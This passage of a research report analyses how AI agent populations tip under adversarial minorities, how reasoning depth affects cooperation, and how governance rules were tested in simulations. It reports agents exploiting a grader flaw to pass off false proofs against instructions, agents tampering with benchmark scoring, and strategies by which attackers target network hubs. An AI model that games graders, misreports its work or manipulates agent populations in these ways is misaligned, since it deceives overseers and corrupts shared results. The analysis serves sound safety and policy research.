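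De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found populations on the other side of the line. They showed each agent what all the others had chosen and asked it to pick one of two opinions. The agents had no memory, and the prompt offered no reward for agreeing. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted nearly all the responses:

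P = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

P is the probability of choosing the first opinion, and m is that opinion's lead, from −1 to 1. β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h is the model's own preference. At its steepest, P rises by β percentage points for each percentage point added to the first opinion's share, so two stable states require a β above 1 and a preference weak enough for the majority to override. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met both conditions with Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% did with ChatGPT.

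A population that attackers have shifted may not shift back when they leave. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to 50 regular Gemma agents, and on one pair of opinions about gender, the population switched sides and stayed there after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents moved the population only while they were present. Magistrali and Shani's populations also drifted back towards their old average when honest agents replaced the attackers. Removing attackers may therefore be enough if their effect lasts only while they are present, but if the population would keep its new opinion without them, the operator also has to reset or outnumber the agents that were never hostile.

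### Why a threshold does not transfer

Suppose a simulated population tips when 20% of its agents are hostile, and a regulator therefore proposes that platforms keep hostile agents below 10%. The safety margin depends on whether the platforms have the same threshold, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

A figure such as "20%" means different things in different studies. De Marzo and colleagues divide the number of stubborn agents by the number of regular ones, so adding 35 stubborn agents to 50 regular ones counts as 70%, although the stubborn agents make up 41% of the whole population.

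The threshold can also change with the size of the population. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a financial market in which harmful agents spread false information to push up a price. A run counts as a collapse if the harmful information spreads widely and either prices or liquidity are severely disrupted. With 100 agents, half the runs collapsed when 4.7% of agents were harmful, which is about 5 agents. With 2,000 agents, the same collapse rate took only 2.2%, or about 44 agents. Applying the small market's percentage to the large one would put the threshold at 94 agents, more than twice the actual number, while applying its count of 5 would put the threshold far too low.

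Zhang and colleagues fit this trend with a threshold proportional to N^−0.222. Extending the fit to 100,000 agents gives a threshold of about 0.9%, or roughly 900 harmful agents, but the share may stop falling before the population gets that large. *Indirect tipping* (2026) found that the threshold settles at a fixed value in large populations when agents play a game about choosing conventions, so the effect of population size depends on what the agents are doing.

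The attackers' position in the network matters even more. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents playing a convention game on a network where a few agents, the hubs, have many connections. To make this feasible, they used tables of how four language models choose after every possible recent history, instead of calling the models. The median tipping share was 2.6% when the attackers were hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 34.9% when they were the least connected agents.

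These three figures are much closer when expressed as shares of participation in interactions. The best-connected 2.5% of agents have 54.8 connections on average, against 8.64 for the whole network. If every connection is equally likely to be used, these agents account for 2.5% × 54.8 / 8.64 = 16% of all participation. The least connected 34.9% have about four connections each, which also gives about 16%. This rough calculation uses medians that pool all the models and conventions, but it suggests that regulators should care less about the number of hostile agents than about their share of participation.

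Changing the network can move the threshold in either direction, depending on the model. These are Passaro and colleagues' median tipping shares for overturning the convention that each model favours, with attackers placed at random:

| Model | Everyone can meet everyone | Four fixed neighbours each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% |
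| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% |

If each agent has only four neighbours, a simulation in which any agent can meet any other would make a Phi-4 population look more than twice as resistant as it is, and a Llama population less resistant than it is.

Memory length probably matters too, because an agent that remembers five encounters can lose all trace of the old convention after five meetings with attackers. There is less direct evidence on this, because Passaro and colleagues kept memory at five encounters throughout, and Flint Ashery and colleagues varied it together with the model and the population size.

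Finally, the threshold depends on what the attackers are promoting. Magistrali and Shani gave their agents an alert with an explicit rule to escalate if a required record was missing. When half the population silently dismissed that alert, the honest agents' dismissal rate stayed at 1.1%. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) reports that a threshold measured on one set of claims did not predict the results for another, because the threshold depended on what each claim asserted.

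The adversarial share interacts with most of the other factors, so its total-order index should be well above its first-order index. A threshold for the share applies to one setting of these factors, so a study that reports one should also give the population size, network, memory, model and task. This includes the collapse threshold that the SWARM project reports for its scripted agents.

### Attackers that adapt

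The attackers in all these experiments on conventions, opinions and alerts repeat one choice however the population responds. Real attackers have goals and can try something else when the first attempt fails.

Attackers' skill changes the result even when their share stays the same. In one of Magistrali and Shani's tests, three silent attackers out of 12 raised the dismissal rate by 7 percentage points, while three that also gave a fixed, expert-sounding reason raised it by 21. The 7-point figure comes from only four runs, but the difference is in the expected direction. On the alert with the explicit rule, adding an argument raised the dismissal rate from 1.1% to 4.9%.

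If the defences stay the same, a threshold measured with fixed attackers is an upper limit on the share that the best attacker would need, because an attacker that can choose among strategies could always choose the simulated one. The share needed may be much lower. On Passaro and colleagues' network, an attacker that places its agents at random needs 16% of the population, but one that first identifies the hubs needs about 3%. An attacker could also test several conventions to see which the population holds most weakly. For Llama 3, that would have cut the requirement from six agents to one.

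Researchers also choose when hostile agents are present. If a population stays tipped after they leave, they need to be present only once. A platform's average share of hostile agents over a year could be 0.4% even though they made up 40% of the population for three or four days.

The upper limit no longer holds if the defenders adapt too. Platforms ban accounts, operators rewrite prompts, and honest agents may learn to distrust a partner that never changes its answer. A market could then withstand a larger share of attackers than the simulation suggests. The direction of the error depends on which side adapts faster, which a sweep over fixed attackers cannot measure. A better design would give the attackers a budget and an objective, let them search for a strategy against each version of the rules, and report the worst result they achieve. This takes more compute because every point in the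 sweep requires a search. The result would still be only as good as the search, but it would account for the attackers' effort as well as their number.

### When nobody plants the attackers

In a sweep, the researcher sets the adversarial share, but in a Google DeepMind experiment it was an outcome. According to Clark in *Import AI 472*, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 formal mathematics problems. All had the same instruction not to cheat, and nobody planted an attacker. The agents could post on a public board and message each other, and every proof that passed the automatic grader went into a library they could all read.

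In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems properly. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader that let it pass off false proofs as real ones. Its submissions appeared in the library, where other agents found them and copied the method. Within half an hour, the remaining 34 problems had been "solved". The agents ended up in four groups:

| Group | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the flaw without hesitation | 9% |
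| Refused at first, then used it | 5% |
| Noticed and objected | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

The adversarial share was the 14% of agents that cheated. This figure depended on the rules of the experiment, so it would be a mistake to use it in another simulation as a property of Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, each problem locked permanently to the first agent to submit, so honest agents saw the pool shrink while they worked. The threat of zero credit was never carried out, and one agent concluded that it was a bluff. Agents that objected filed complaints to a channel that nobody read during the run.

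The share also depended on when the problems ran out. Only 38 agents noticed the flaw, and 14 of those (37%) used it. With a few hundred problems instead of 71, many of the other 62 would probably have noticed it too. If all of them had, and had split the same way, about 37 of the 100 agents would have cheated. But the objectors might also have had time to organise, which could have lowered the share. The Next Web adds that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but neither account says whether the 14% share did. The July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated to tamper with a benchmark's scoring, suggests that such recruitment isn't limited to one experiment.

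A simulation goes wrong when it fixes a share that is really an outcome, as a small model shows. Suppose each honest agent in a market observes one random agent a day and, if that agent is cheating, has a 50% chance of starting to cheat too. Audits catch 40% of the cheating agents each day, and their operators reset them to honest behaviour. If s is the share of cheating agents, imitation raises s by 0.5 × s × (1 − s) a day and audits lower it by 0.4 × s. The two balance when 1 − s = 0.8, so s settles at 20%.

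The share of cheating settles at the same level whether the market starts with 1% cheating or 60%, so a sweep over nonzero starting shares would show no long-run difference. Changing the audits would have a large effect. If they caught 45% a day instead of 40%, the share would fall to 10%, and at 50% cheating would die out. A simulation that fixes the share at 20% could not show this benefit, or the damage from a rule that makes successful cheating easier to see and copy, as the shared library did.

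The share of adversarial agents can change during a run, so researchers can treat the starting share as a factor and the final share as an output, and include runs that start with no attackers. They also have to decide which agents count as adversarial, which is simple when the researchers planted the attackers and harder when agents changed during the run. In the DeepMind experiment, for example, one agent confirmed on its own copy that the flaw worked, declined to use it and warned everyone else. Some agents that did use the flaw also sent the organisers proposals for fixing it.

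## Varying the reasoning depth

Reasoning depth is how far an agent thinks ahead before it acts. Researchers measure it in at least four ways, and a result found with one may not hold for another.

*Level-k reasoning*, a term from game theory, classifies agents by how many steps they reason about each other's choices. A level-0 agent ignores what the others will do, a level-1 agent responds to what level-0 agents would do, a level-2 agent responds to level-1 agents, and so on. The *reasoning budget* is how much text a language model may generate before it answers. Developers usually offer it as an effort setting or a thinking mode that users can switch on. The *planning horizon* is the number of future rounds an agent takes into account. *Recursion depth* is the number of layers of agents calling other agents, such as a purchasing agent that calls a research agent, which then calls a translation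 agent.

These measures can vary independently. A model can write ten pages about its own payoff without considering what the other player expects, and a model whose training data included the Prisoner's Dilemma may give the standard game-theoretic answer with no written reasoning. With recursion, instructions can also get lost between layers. If each agent passes on a platform's rule 90% of the time, an agent three layers down receives it only about 73% of the time, however carefully it reasons.

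### What extra steps do to a population

In one guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 agents pick at random, so they average 50. Level-1 agents expect an average of 50 and pick 33.3, level-2 agents pick 22.2, and each further level multiplies the guess by two thirds. A population's average therefore falls towards 0 as its agents reason more deeply.

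Depth doesn't always help the individual agent, though. In a large population of level-1 agents, the winning number is 22.2:

| Level of one newcomer | Its guess | Distance from the winning number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 15.6 |
| No limit | 0 | 22.2 |

The level-5 agent does worse than the level-1 agents because it credits them with reasoning that they don't do.

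In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, each extra level of reasoning removes one round of cooperation. If a level-0 agent cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, a level-1 agent defects in round 10, because its partner can't retaliate afterwards. A level-2 agent expects this and defects from round 9. A level-10 agent never cooperates. Two agents at level k earn 30 − 2k points each, so each agent's score falls from 30 to 10 as k rises from 0 to 10.

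The effect of deeper reasoning on cooperation depends on how depth is defined. In the same game, more levels of reasoning reduce cooperation, but a longer planning horizon increases it. Against the copying partner, an agent that considers only the current round defects, because defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. An agent that considers two rounds can get 8 points by cooperating now and defecting next time, but only 6 by defecting twice, so it cooperates now. If it replans every round, it keeps postponing defection until the last round.

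### Reasoning models in public goods games

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven copies of a model at a time in a public goods game. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The pool grew by 60%, and its members shared it equally. With all seven in one pool, a contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it, although the group gets 1.6.

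Each round, the agents also chose between two institutions with separate pools. One had no sanctions. In the other, members could spend extra tokens on each other, and each token spent either gave another member one token or took away three. An agent would finish the round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed. The prompt gave the agents no goal.

| Model | Average contribution | Choices of 15 or more | Choices of 5 or less | Tokens earned per round |
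|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 92% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 83% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 77% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 53% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 66% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 11% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 0% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 44% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 24% | 69% | 39.8 |

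The o1 and o3 models, which are reasoning models, all contributed less than any of the other models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran each model five times, except o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, which they ran once each. The pattern held when they changed the payoffs or rewrote the prompt, but they tested this only with Llama and o1-mini, the models at the two extremes.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found a similar gap in one-shot games. These are cooperation rates over 100 trials, without and then with reasoning:

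| Comparison | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

### Depth or training?

GPT-4o and o1 differ in training as well as in how much they write. Developers give reasoning models extra reinforcement learning, much of it on problems with a checkable answer, and this might teach a model to look for the highest score in anything that resembles an exercise. Comparing the two models can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of the reasoning itself. The Claude comparison comes closer because it switches reasoning on within one model, and cooperation fell by only 4 and 6 points. (DeepSeek's drop in the Prisoner's Dilemma was even smaller,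 but its cooperation rate could fall by at most 3 points.) Results from one model can't show how much of o1's behaviour comes from training, but they are a good reason not to attribute all of it to reasoning depth.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) adds to that doubt. Its agents wrote private thoughts before acting each round, in a task where they lost nothing by helping others. Explicit reasoning about defection, such as plans to withhold help, appeared in 39.3% of o3's thoughts but in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. All three models reasoned before they acted, so reasoning alone can't explain the difference.

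Changing the reasoning budget within one model is a cleaner test, but the results so far conflict. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o work through a list of steps before choosing in the public goods game. Cooperation fell from 96% with one step to 33% with fifteen. However, GPT-4o had also written the lists, and one ended with an instruction to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", so adding steps changed the instructions as well as the amount of reasoning.

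With o3-mini, contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. Earnings fell, and at high effort they were below the 40 tokens agents would have had if nobody had contributed. The cause must be punishment, since nothing else in the game destroys tokens. Contributions of 12.6 should have brought average earnings to about 47.5, so punishment reduced average earnings by about 10.6 tokens a round. Measuring only contributions would have made more reasoning look helpful.

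Choices also became more extreme at high effort, which the average contribution does not show. At low effort, 93% of choices were between the two extremes in the table, while at high effort 95% were at one extreme or the other. This result comes from a single run, so it needs repeating before anybody relies on it.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven open models through four repeated games of up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the agents could see. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, a longer memory reduced cooperation. GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, cooperated 92.1% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it saw two past rounds, and 20.6% when it saw 80. When they removed the written reasoning from models that had been prompted to produce it, cooperation generally declined more slowly as memory grew. The effect of reasoning therefore depends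 on how much memory the interaction protocol allows, and a test at one memory length could easily miss it.

The content of the models' reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on reasoning that considered long-term benefits, which is closer to lengthening its planning horizon than to enlarging its reasoning budget. With 80 rounds of memory, its cooperation rose by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points across the four games. Since 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, the model may partly have learned to cooperate regardless of the reasoning. But the training examples came from one game and the effect carried over to three others, including games with different names for the actions, so the model can't have just memorised an answer.

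Even within one model, turning thinking on can change more than the reasoning depth, because the thinking mode has usually had training of its own. Comparing low with high effort is therefore better than comparing thinking off with on. The effort setting doesn't fix how much the model reasons, so researchers should also record how much text it actually generated.

### Did the finding hold for newer models?

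The 2025 experiments used models that developers have since replaced. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models in four one-shot social dilemmas, and all six defected throughout, with or without reasoning. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) found that eight of nine models defected essentially every time in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The ninth, GPT-4o, was the oldest and switched between cooperating and defecting. The study took ten samples per setting, so a model that cooperates a quarter of the time could still have shown no cooperation by chance.

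The gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models has closed in these games because the newer models defect even without reasoning. Reasoning depth may still affect behaviour, but it can't make a model that always defects any less cooperative. Testing for an effect therefore requires games where the models' behaviour can still change.

Kundu and colleagues created such a game by telling each agent how similar its partner was to itself. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. Their formal model of this behaviour has one parameter, b, which is the probability an agent assigns to its partner making the same change of action as it does, rather than keeping its current action. With the payoffs used for the ten-round game, an agent that abandons mutual cooperation expects 5 − 4b points instead of 3, so cooperation is stable once b reaches 0.5.

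Higher reasoning effort brought the models' choices closer to this formal model. Here, reasoning about the other agent's reasoning leads to cooperation, because the agent concludes that a near-copy of itself will arrive at the same action.

Tewolde and colleagues also found that the newer models cooperated much more when they could sign binding contracts or delegate their choice to a mediator. Their stated reason was mostly that this best served their own interests. These results suggest that reasoning makes recent models follow incentives more closely, whether or not the incentives favor cooperation. A simulation with a small reasoning budget may therefore understate how strongly agents respond to a rule and how readily they find its loopholes.

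### A fishery that governs itself

GovSim (Piatti et al., 2024) is a simulated fishery in which language-model agents must limit their catch or run out of fish. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, September 2026) lets the agents write their own laws. Five agents, all running on the same model, share a lake for up to 12 rounds. The fish left after each harvest double, up to the lake's capacity, and each agent needs 7 fish a round to survive. The agents propose laws as short programs and vote on them, and every law that passes runs automatically. A law can cap catches, redistribute savings or expel members.

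In the easy version, the lake can supply 50 fish a round, well above the 35 that five agents need. In the harshest version, its capacity shrinks until it can supply only 28, enough for four. Rehm's main measure is whether a community lasts all 12 rounds without anybody starving. Expelled agents don't count as starved. Each row below pools five runs from each of eight models:

| Condition | Lasted without starvation | Average number of agents left |
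|---|---|---|
| Plenty, no laws | 52.5% | 3.12 |
| Plenty, laws | 75.0% | 3.98 |
| Scarcity, no laws | 0% | 0.45 |
| Scarcity, laws | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| Scarcity, laws and extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 |
| Scarcity, laws and a stocked treasury | 27.5% | 1.40 |

The benefit of laws under plenty is uncertain because it loses statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. Under scarcity, extended reasoning raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 40 to 11, and all eleven communities succeeded by reducing their membership. Without extended reasoning, agents in the harsh version passed 5 of the 147 expulsion laws they proposed, compared with 47 of 156 with it. Extended reasoning also raised the approval rate for all proposals from 24% to 62%.

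The success rate overstates how well extended reasoning worked. Fifteen of the 40 communities with extended reasoning had survivors at the end, but these communities averaged only 2.2 members, although the lake could feed four. The 13 surviving communities with a stocked treasury averaged 4.3 members. A regulator who cared about the number of survivors would choose the treasury, even though the two conditions have the same success rate.

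The average also combines very different results from individual models. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano each went from no successes in five runs to three. Qwen 3.5 Flash did much worse with extended reasoning. Its average run shortened from 10.4 rounds to 2.8, and no community reached the end. One of the eight models in the average, Mistral Large 3, probably reasoned no more than before because its hosted version didn't support the reasoning mode.

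Rehm tested the vote separately by giving five models identical ballots on an expulsion law, once with reasoning and once without, using matched seeds. Over 1,800 pairs of ballots, reasoning lowered approval by 2.0 percentage points when fish were plentiful, raised it by 9.7 when there were just enough, and raised it by 13.7 under fatal scarcity. Reasoning therefore made agents slightly less willing to expel a member when this would achieve nothing, and more willing when it might save the rest. This is better evidence about reasoning depth than a comparison of two models, though it concerns a single vote, not how a community fares.

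### Beyond the tested depth

A straight line through the results from a few tested budgets doesn't reliably predict results at future agents' budgets, even in the simple games. In the guessing game, the average falls by 16.7 between level 0 and level 1. If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach 0 at level 3 and be negative at level 4, but the actual average at level 3 is 14.8. In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, each added level lowers an agent's score by 2 points up to level 10, and further levels have no effect.

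Real models also respond unevenly to deeper reasoning. In Li and Shirado's test, cooperation had dropped by about 60% after five or six reasoning steps. At that rate it would have reached zero before the tenth step, but it levelled off and was still 33% at the fifteenth. For o3-mini, the share of choices to give 5 tokens or fewer went from 7% at low effort to 0% at medium and 30% at high, so testing only the first two settings would have suggested that more effort eliminates free-riding.

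Deeper reasoning can also make new strategies available. If a model needs 20,000 words of reasoning to find a loophole in a market rule, a simulation that stops it at 5,000 will never show the loophole, however many seeds the researchers run. Researchers should test the reasoning budgets that operators use and at least one well above them, and make no claims about budgets larger than those they tested.

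### Depth and the adversarial share

Suppose a tenth of the players in the guessing game are saboteurs who always pick 100. Level-1 agents still pick 33.3, so the average rises from 33.3 to 40. Agents that reason without limit and know about the saboteurs move from 0 to 16.7, which is two thirds of the new average of 25. The saboteurs raise the shallow population's average by 6.7 and the deep one's by 25, because deep agents raise their guesses in response to the saboteurs and then again in response to each other. If the deep agents didn't know about the saboteurs, they would stay at 0 and the average would rise by only 10.

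Deeper reasoning can amplify an attack. In the invented market, it raised harm only when the share of adversarial agents was high. It could also protect a population if honest agents use it to check what others tell them.

Li and Shirado come nearest to testing the combination. They formed groups of four from GPT-4o and o1 in every proportion and had each group play ten rounds of a public goods game. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, and GPT-4o cooperated less as the rounds went on. The effect of o1 on its partners resembled that of a hostile minority, although nobody had told it to work against them. Unlike the committed minorities in the convention games, o1 adapted, and it cooperated more when it played with GPT-4o. The experiment still confounds reasoning depth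 with training, because the two kinds of agent were different models.

A cleaner design would use one model throughout and set the reasoning budgets of honest and hostile agents separately, since a shared budget can't show whether extra reasoning helps hostile agents more than honest ones. Three budgets for each group and hostile shares of 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% give 30 settings, because only the honest agents' budget varies when there are no hostile agents. At 20 seeds per setting, that takes 600 runs.

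## A worked example of governance rules tested on scripted agents

Regulators mostly control the rules, not the agents, so they want to know what happens when a rule changes. SWARM (System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems) is a simulation framework for testing this. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) used it to test taxes, audits, freezes and liability for harm on small populations of scripted agents. They concluded that strict rules can greatly reduce welfare without making a market safer. They published enough detail to trace most of their results to a cause, and several of those causes are in the scoring or the set-up.

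### How the simulation scores an interaction

Each scenario has five to ten agents, runs for 20 epochs of 15 steps, and uses five seeds. Honest agents do their tasks well. Opportunistic agents put in less effort and go for quick gains. Deceptive agents look productive without doing anything useful, and adversarial agents try to cause harm.

The program combines four observable signals, such as task progress and the amount of rejected work, into a raw score v̂. It then turns the score into a probability p that the interaction is beneficial:

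p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v̂))

A score of 0 gives p = 0.5. With the default weights on the signals, honest agents average 0.742 and adversarial agents 0.098. Each interaction has an expected surplus S for the two agents involved and an expected harm E to everyone else:

S = p·s⁺ − (1 − p)·s⁻

E = (1 − p)·h

Here s⁺ is the gain from a good interaction, s⁻ is the loss from a bad one, and h is the harm that a bad one does to others. In the baseline scenario, these are 2, 1 and 2, so an interaction with p = 0.7 has a surplus of 1.1 and a harm of 0.6. The payoffs to the agent that starts the interaction, a, and its partner, b, are:

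π_a = θS − τ − C_a − ρ_a E + w·r_a

π_b = (1 − θ)S + τ − C_b − ρ_b E + w·r_b

θ is the first agent's share of the surplus, τ is a payment from one agent to the other, C is the cost of taxes, audits and other rules, and w·r is a bonus for reputation. ρ is the liability parameter, the fraction of the harm that each agent has to pay for.

Welfare is the total of the agents' payoffs. Toxicity is the average of 1 − p over the interactions agents accepted. According to SWARM's project page, a toxicity above 0.3 is a sign of serious problems.

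### The liability sweep

Aiersilan and Savitt raised ρ from 0 to 1 for both parties. The last column, added here, is the fall in welfare since the previous row divided by the rise in ρ:

| Liability ρ | Toxicity | Welfare | Fall in welfare per unit of ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.315 | 262.14 | |
| 0.1 | 0.315 | 229.18 | 329.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.315 | 163.24 | 329.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.315 | 97.32 | 329.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.315 | 31.38 | 329.7 |
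| 1.0 | 0.315 | −67.51 | 329.6 |

This is a straight line. The formula 262.14 − 329.65ρ gives every welfare figure in the table to within 0.01.

This follows from the payoff formulas, because adding π_a and π_b cancels τ and leaves S − 2ρE, plus terms that don't contain ρ. Nothing in the scripted agents' behaviour depends on ρ, so they have the same interactions at every value of ρ, and total welfare has to fall in a straight line with a slope of twice the total harm. The slope corresponds to about 262 accepted interactions with an average harm of 0.63 each. Those interactions would produce a surplus of about 276, close to the total welfare of 262 in the table at ρ = 0, and taxes and other costs could account for the difference.

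The variation between seeds also follows from the formulas. The standard deviation of welfare falls from 13.30 at ρ = 0 to 8.00 at ρ = 0.5, then rises to 12.27 at ρ = 1. If welfare is linear in ρ for each seed, its variance between seeds must be quadratic in ρ. A quadratic fitted to the variances at those three points gives standard deviations of 11.76, 9.23 and 8.64 for the other three rows, which match the reported figures exactly.

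The sweep therefore returns an accounting identity. One run per seed, with p recorded for each interaction, would have been enough to calculate the whole table by hand. Researchers can easily catch this problem in any simulation that, like this one, gives the same run for the same seed. They can run two settings of a factor with one seed and compare the logs. If the logs differ only in the payoffs, the factor had no effect on behaviour.

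Aiersilan and Savitt recognise that liability did not change the quality of the interactions. But they conclude that full liability, ρ = 1, makes the market unsustainable at this level of harm. The formulas don't support this, because at ρ = 1 each agent pays for all of the harm, so together they pay for it twice. They pay for it once at ρ = 0.5, where welfare is still 97.

Measured welfare also falls because it includes harm to outsiders only when agents pay for it. At ρ = 0, agents pay nothing, so the measure omits about 165 units of harm. If agents' liability payments go to the people harmed, raising ρ only changes who bears the loss, and the total for agents and outsiders together is 262 − 165 = 97 in every row of the table.

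### When agents can respond

In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that economists can't predict the effect of a new policy from relationships they observed under an old one, because people change their decisions when policy changes. This became known as the *Lucas critique*. One of his examples was the historical tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. If a government tried to use this to reduce unemployment by keeping inflation permanently high, firms and workers would come to expect the inflation and build it into prices and wages, and high inflation would no longer come with low unemployment.

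Scripted agents that ignore a rule are an extreme case of the problem. At ρ = 1, they lose money on average but keep trading because their script has no instruction to stop.

Suppose instead that agents refused any interaction with a negative expected payoff. With the baseline values, an equal split of the surplus, and no payments, other costs or reputation, an agent's payoff is (3p − 1)/2 − 2ρ(1 − p). This is positive when

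p > (0.5 + 2ρ) / (1.5 + 2ρ)

With no liability, agents would accept anything above p = 0.33. The cut-off would rise to 0.60 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.71 at ρ = 1. The average honest agent, at 0.742, would still find partners, but worse agents would lose theirs as liability rose. Toxicity would fall, and expected welfare could not become negative, because no agent would accept an expected loss.

Aiersilan and Savitt tested something similar in a companion experiment with Mesa, a toolkit for agent-based modelling. When agents could adapt their threshold for accepting interactions, toxicity was 34% lower and welfare 137% higher. They also report that when agents could learn to improve their work after a rejection, welfare was higher than with non-adaptive agents at every level of liability. They conclude that the main sweep showed a collapse because its agents did not respond, and the straight line supports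 this conclusion.

The companion results show that agents' responses affect the outcome, but they don't predict how real agents would respond. Part of the 34% fall in toxicity is arithmetic, since refusing the worst interactions always lowers the average toxicity of the rest. The 137% rise in welfare is hard to interpret without the starting value. If welfare started at −67.5, its value at ρ = 1 in the main sweep, it would only reach about +25. The researchers also chose which responses were possible. Operators facing real liability might take more care, but they might also hide the harm or move to a platform without the rule.

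### The 40% cost of strict governance

The study's most quotable finding is that strict governance reduced welfare by 40.2% and left toxicity unchanged. It comes from comparing these two scenarios:

| | Baseline | Strict governance |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunistic agents | 1 | 2 |
| Deceptive agents | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial agents | 0 | 1 |
| Gain from a good interaction | 2.0 | 2.5 |
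| Loss from a bad interaction | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Harm to others from a bad interaction | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Weight on reputation | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Transaction tax | None | 10% |
| Toxicity at which an agent is frozen | None | 0.35 |
| Chance of an audit | None | 25% |
| Reputation lost per epoch | None | 15% |
| **Toxicity** | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| **Welfare** | 181.4 | 108.5 |

Only the four rows from the transaction tax down to reputation loss are governance rules. The strict scenario also has different payoffs and two more agents, one of which sets out to cause harm. The new payoffs raise the surplus from an interaction with p = 0.7 from 1.1 to 1.3, but they also increase the loss from a typical interaction with an adversarial agent from 0.7 to 1.1. The 40% gap reflects all these changes together, so it can't be attributed to the rules alone.

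The equal toxicity is just as hard to interpret. An extra opportunist and an adversary would normally make a market more toxic, so the rules may have offset that increase. To find out, researchers would have to run the strict scenario's agents and payoffs without the rules.

Aiersilan and Savitt did run part of this comparison. They varied each rule separately while keeping the rest of the strict scenario the same, which gives a much fairer test:

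| Change to the strict scenario | Welfare | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 108.5 | 0.300 |
| No audits | 111.9 | 0.299 |
| No loss of reputation | 117.7 | 0.292 |
| No tax | 136.2 | 0.294 |
| Freezes only above a toxicity of 0.80 | 147.0 | 0.327 |

The tax, the audits and the loss of reputation reduced welfare with no sign of a safety benefit. The strict freeze rule reduced welfare the most, but it also reduced toxicity from 0.327 to 0.300, a difference of about four times its standard error. A regulator who read only the headline would miss this safety benefit.

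Adding these effects isn't a reliable way to find how much all the rules together reduce welfare, because the rules may interact. The sum would put the loss under strict governance at about 42%, so 40% may be roughly right, but the comparison with the baseline doesn't establish it.

The welfare measure also counts the tax as what Aiersilan and Savitt call a pure deadweight loss, meaning that nobody gains what the agents lose. A real tax raises revenue, so some of the 28 units the agents lost to the simulated tax would be available for public spending or for compensating victims.

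### Results built into the scripts

Raising the chance of an audit from 0 to 50% barely changed toxicity, which stayed between 0.298 and 0.300. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that audits may already deter as much as they can at low rates, or that the penalties are too weak. A more likely explanation, which they list among their limitations, is that most of the agents treat audits as an accounting penalty and never change what they do. The result therefore provides no evidence about whether audits would deter agents that can change their behavior.

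Similarly, they suggest that losing reputation "demotivates" cooperative agents, but scripted agents have no motivation. Reducing reputation lowers their payoffs directly because reputation is a term in the payoff formula.

The sweep of the freeze rule looks more informative because it has a clear optimum:

| Toxicity at which an agent is frozen | Welfare | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 38.2 | 0.335 |
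| 0.35 | 108.5 | 0.300 |
| 0.50 | 143.9 | 0.333 |
| 0.65 | 147.0 | 0.327 |
| 0.80 | 147.0 | 0.327 |

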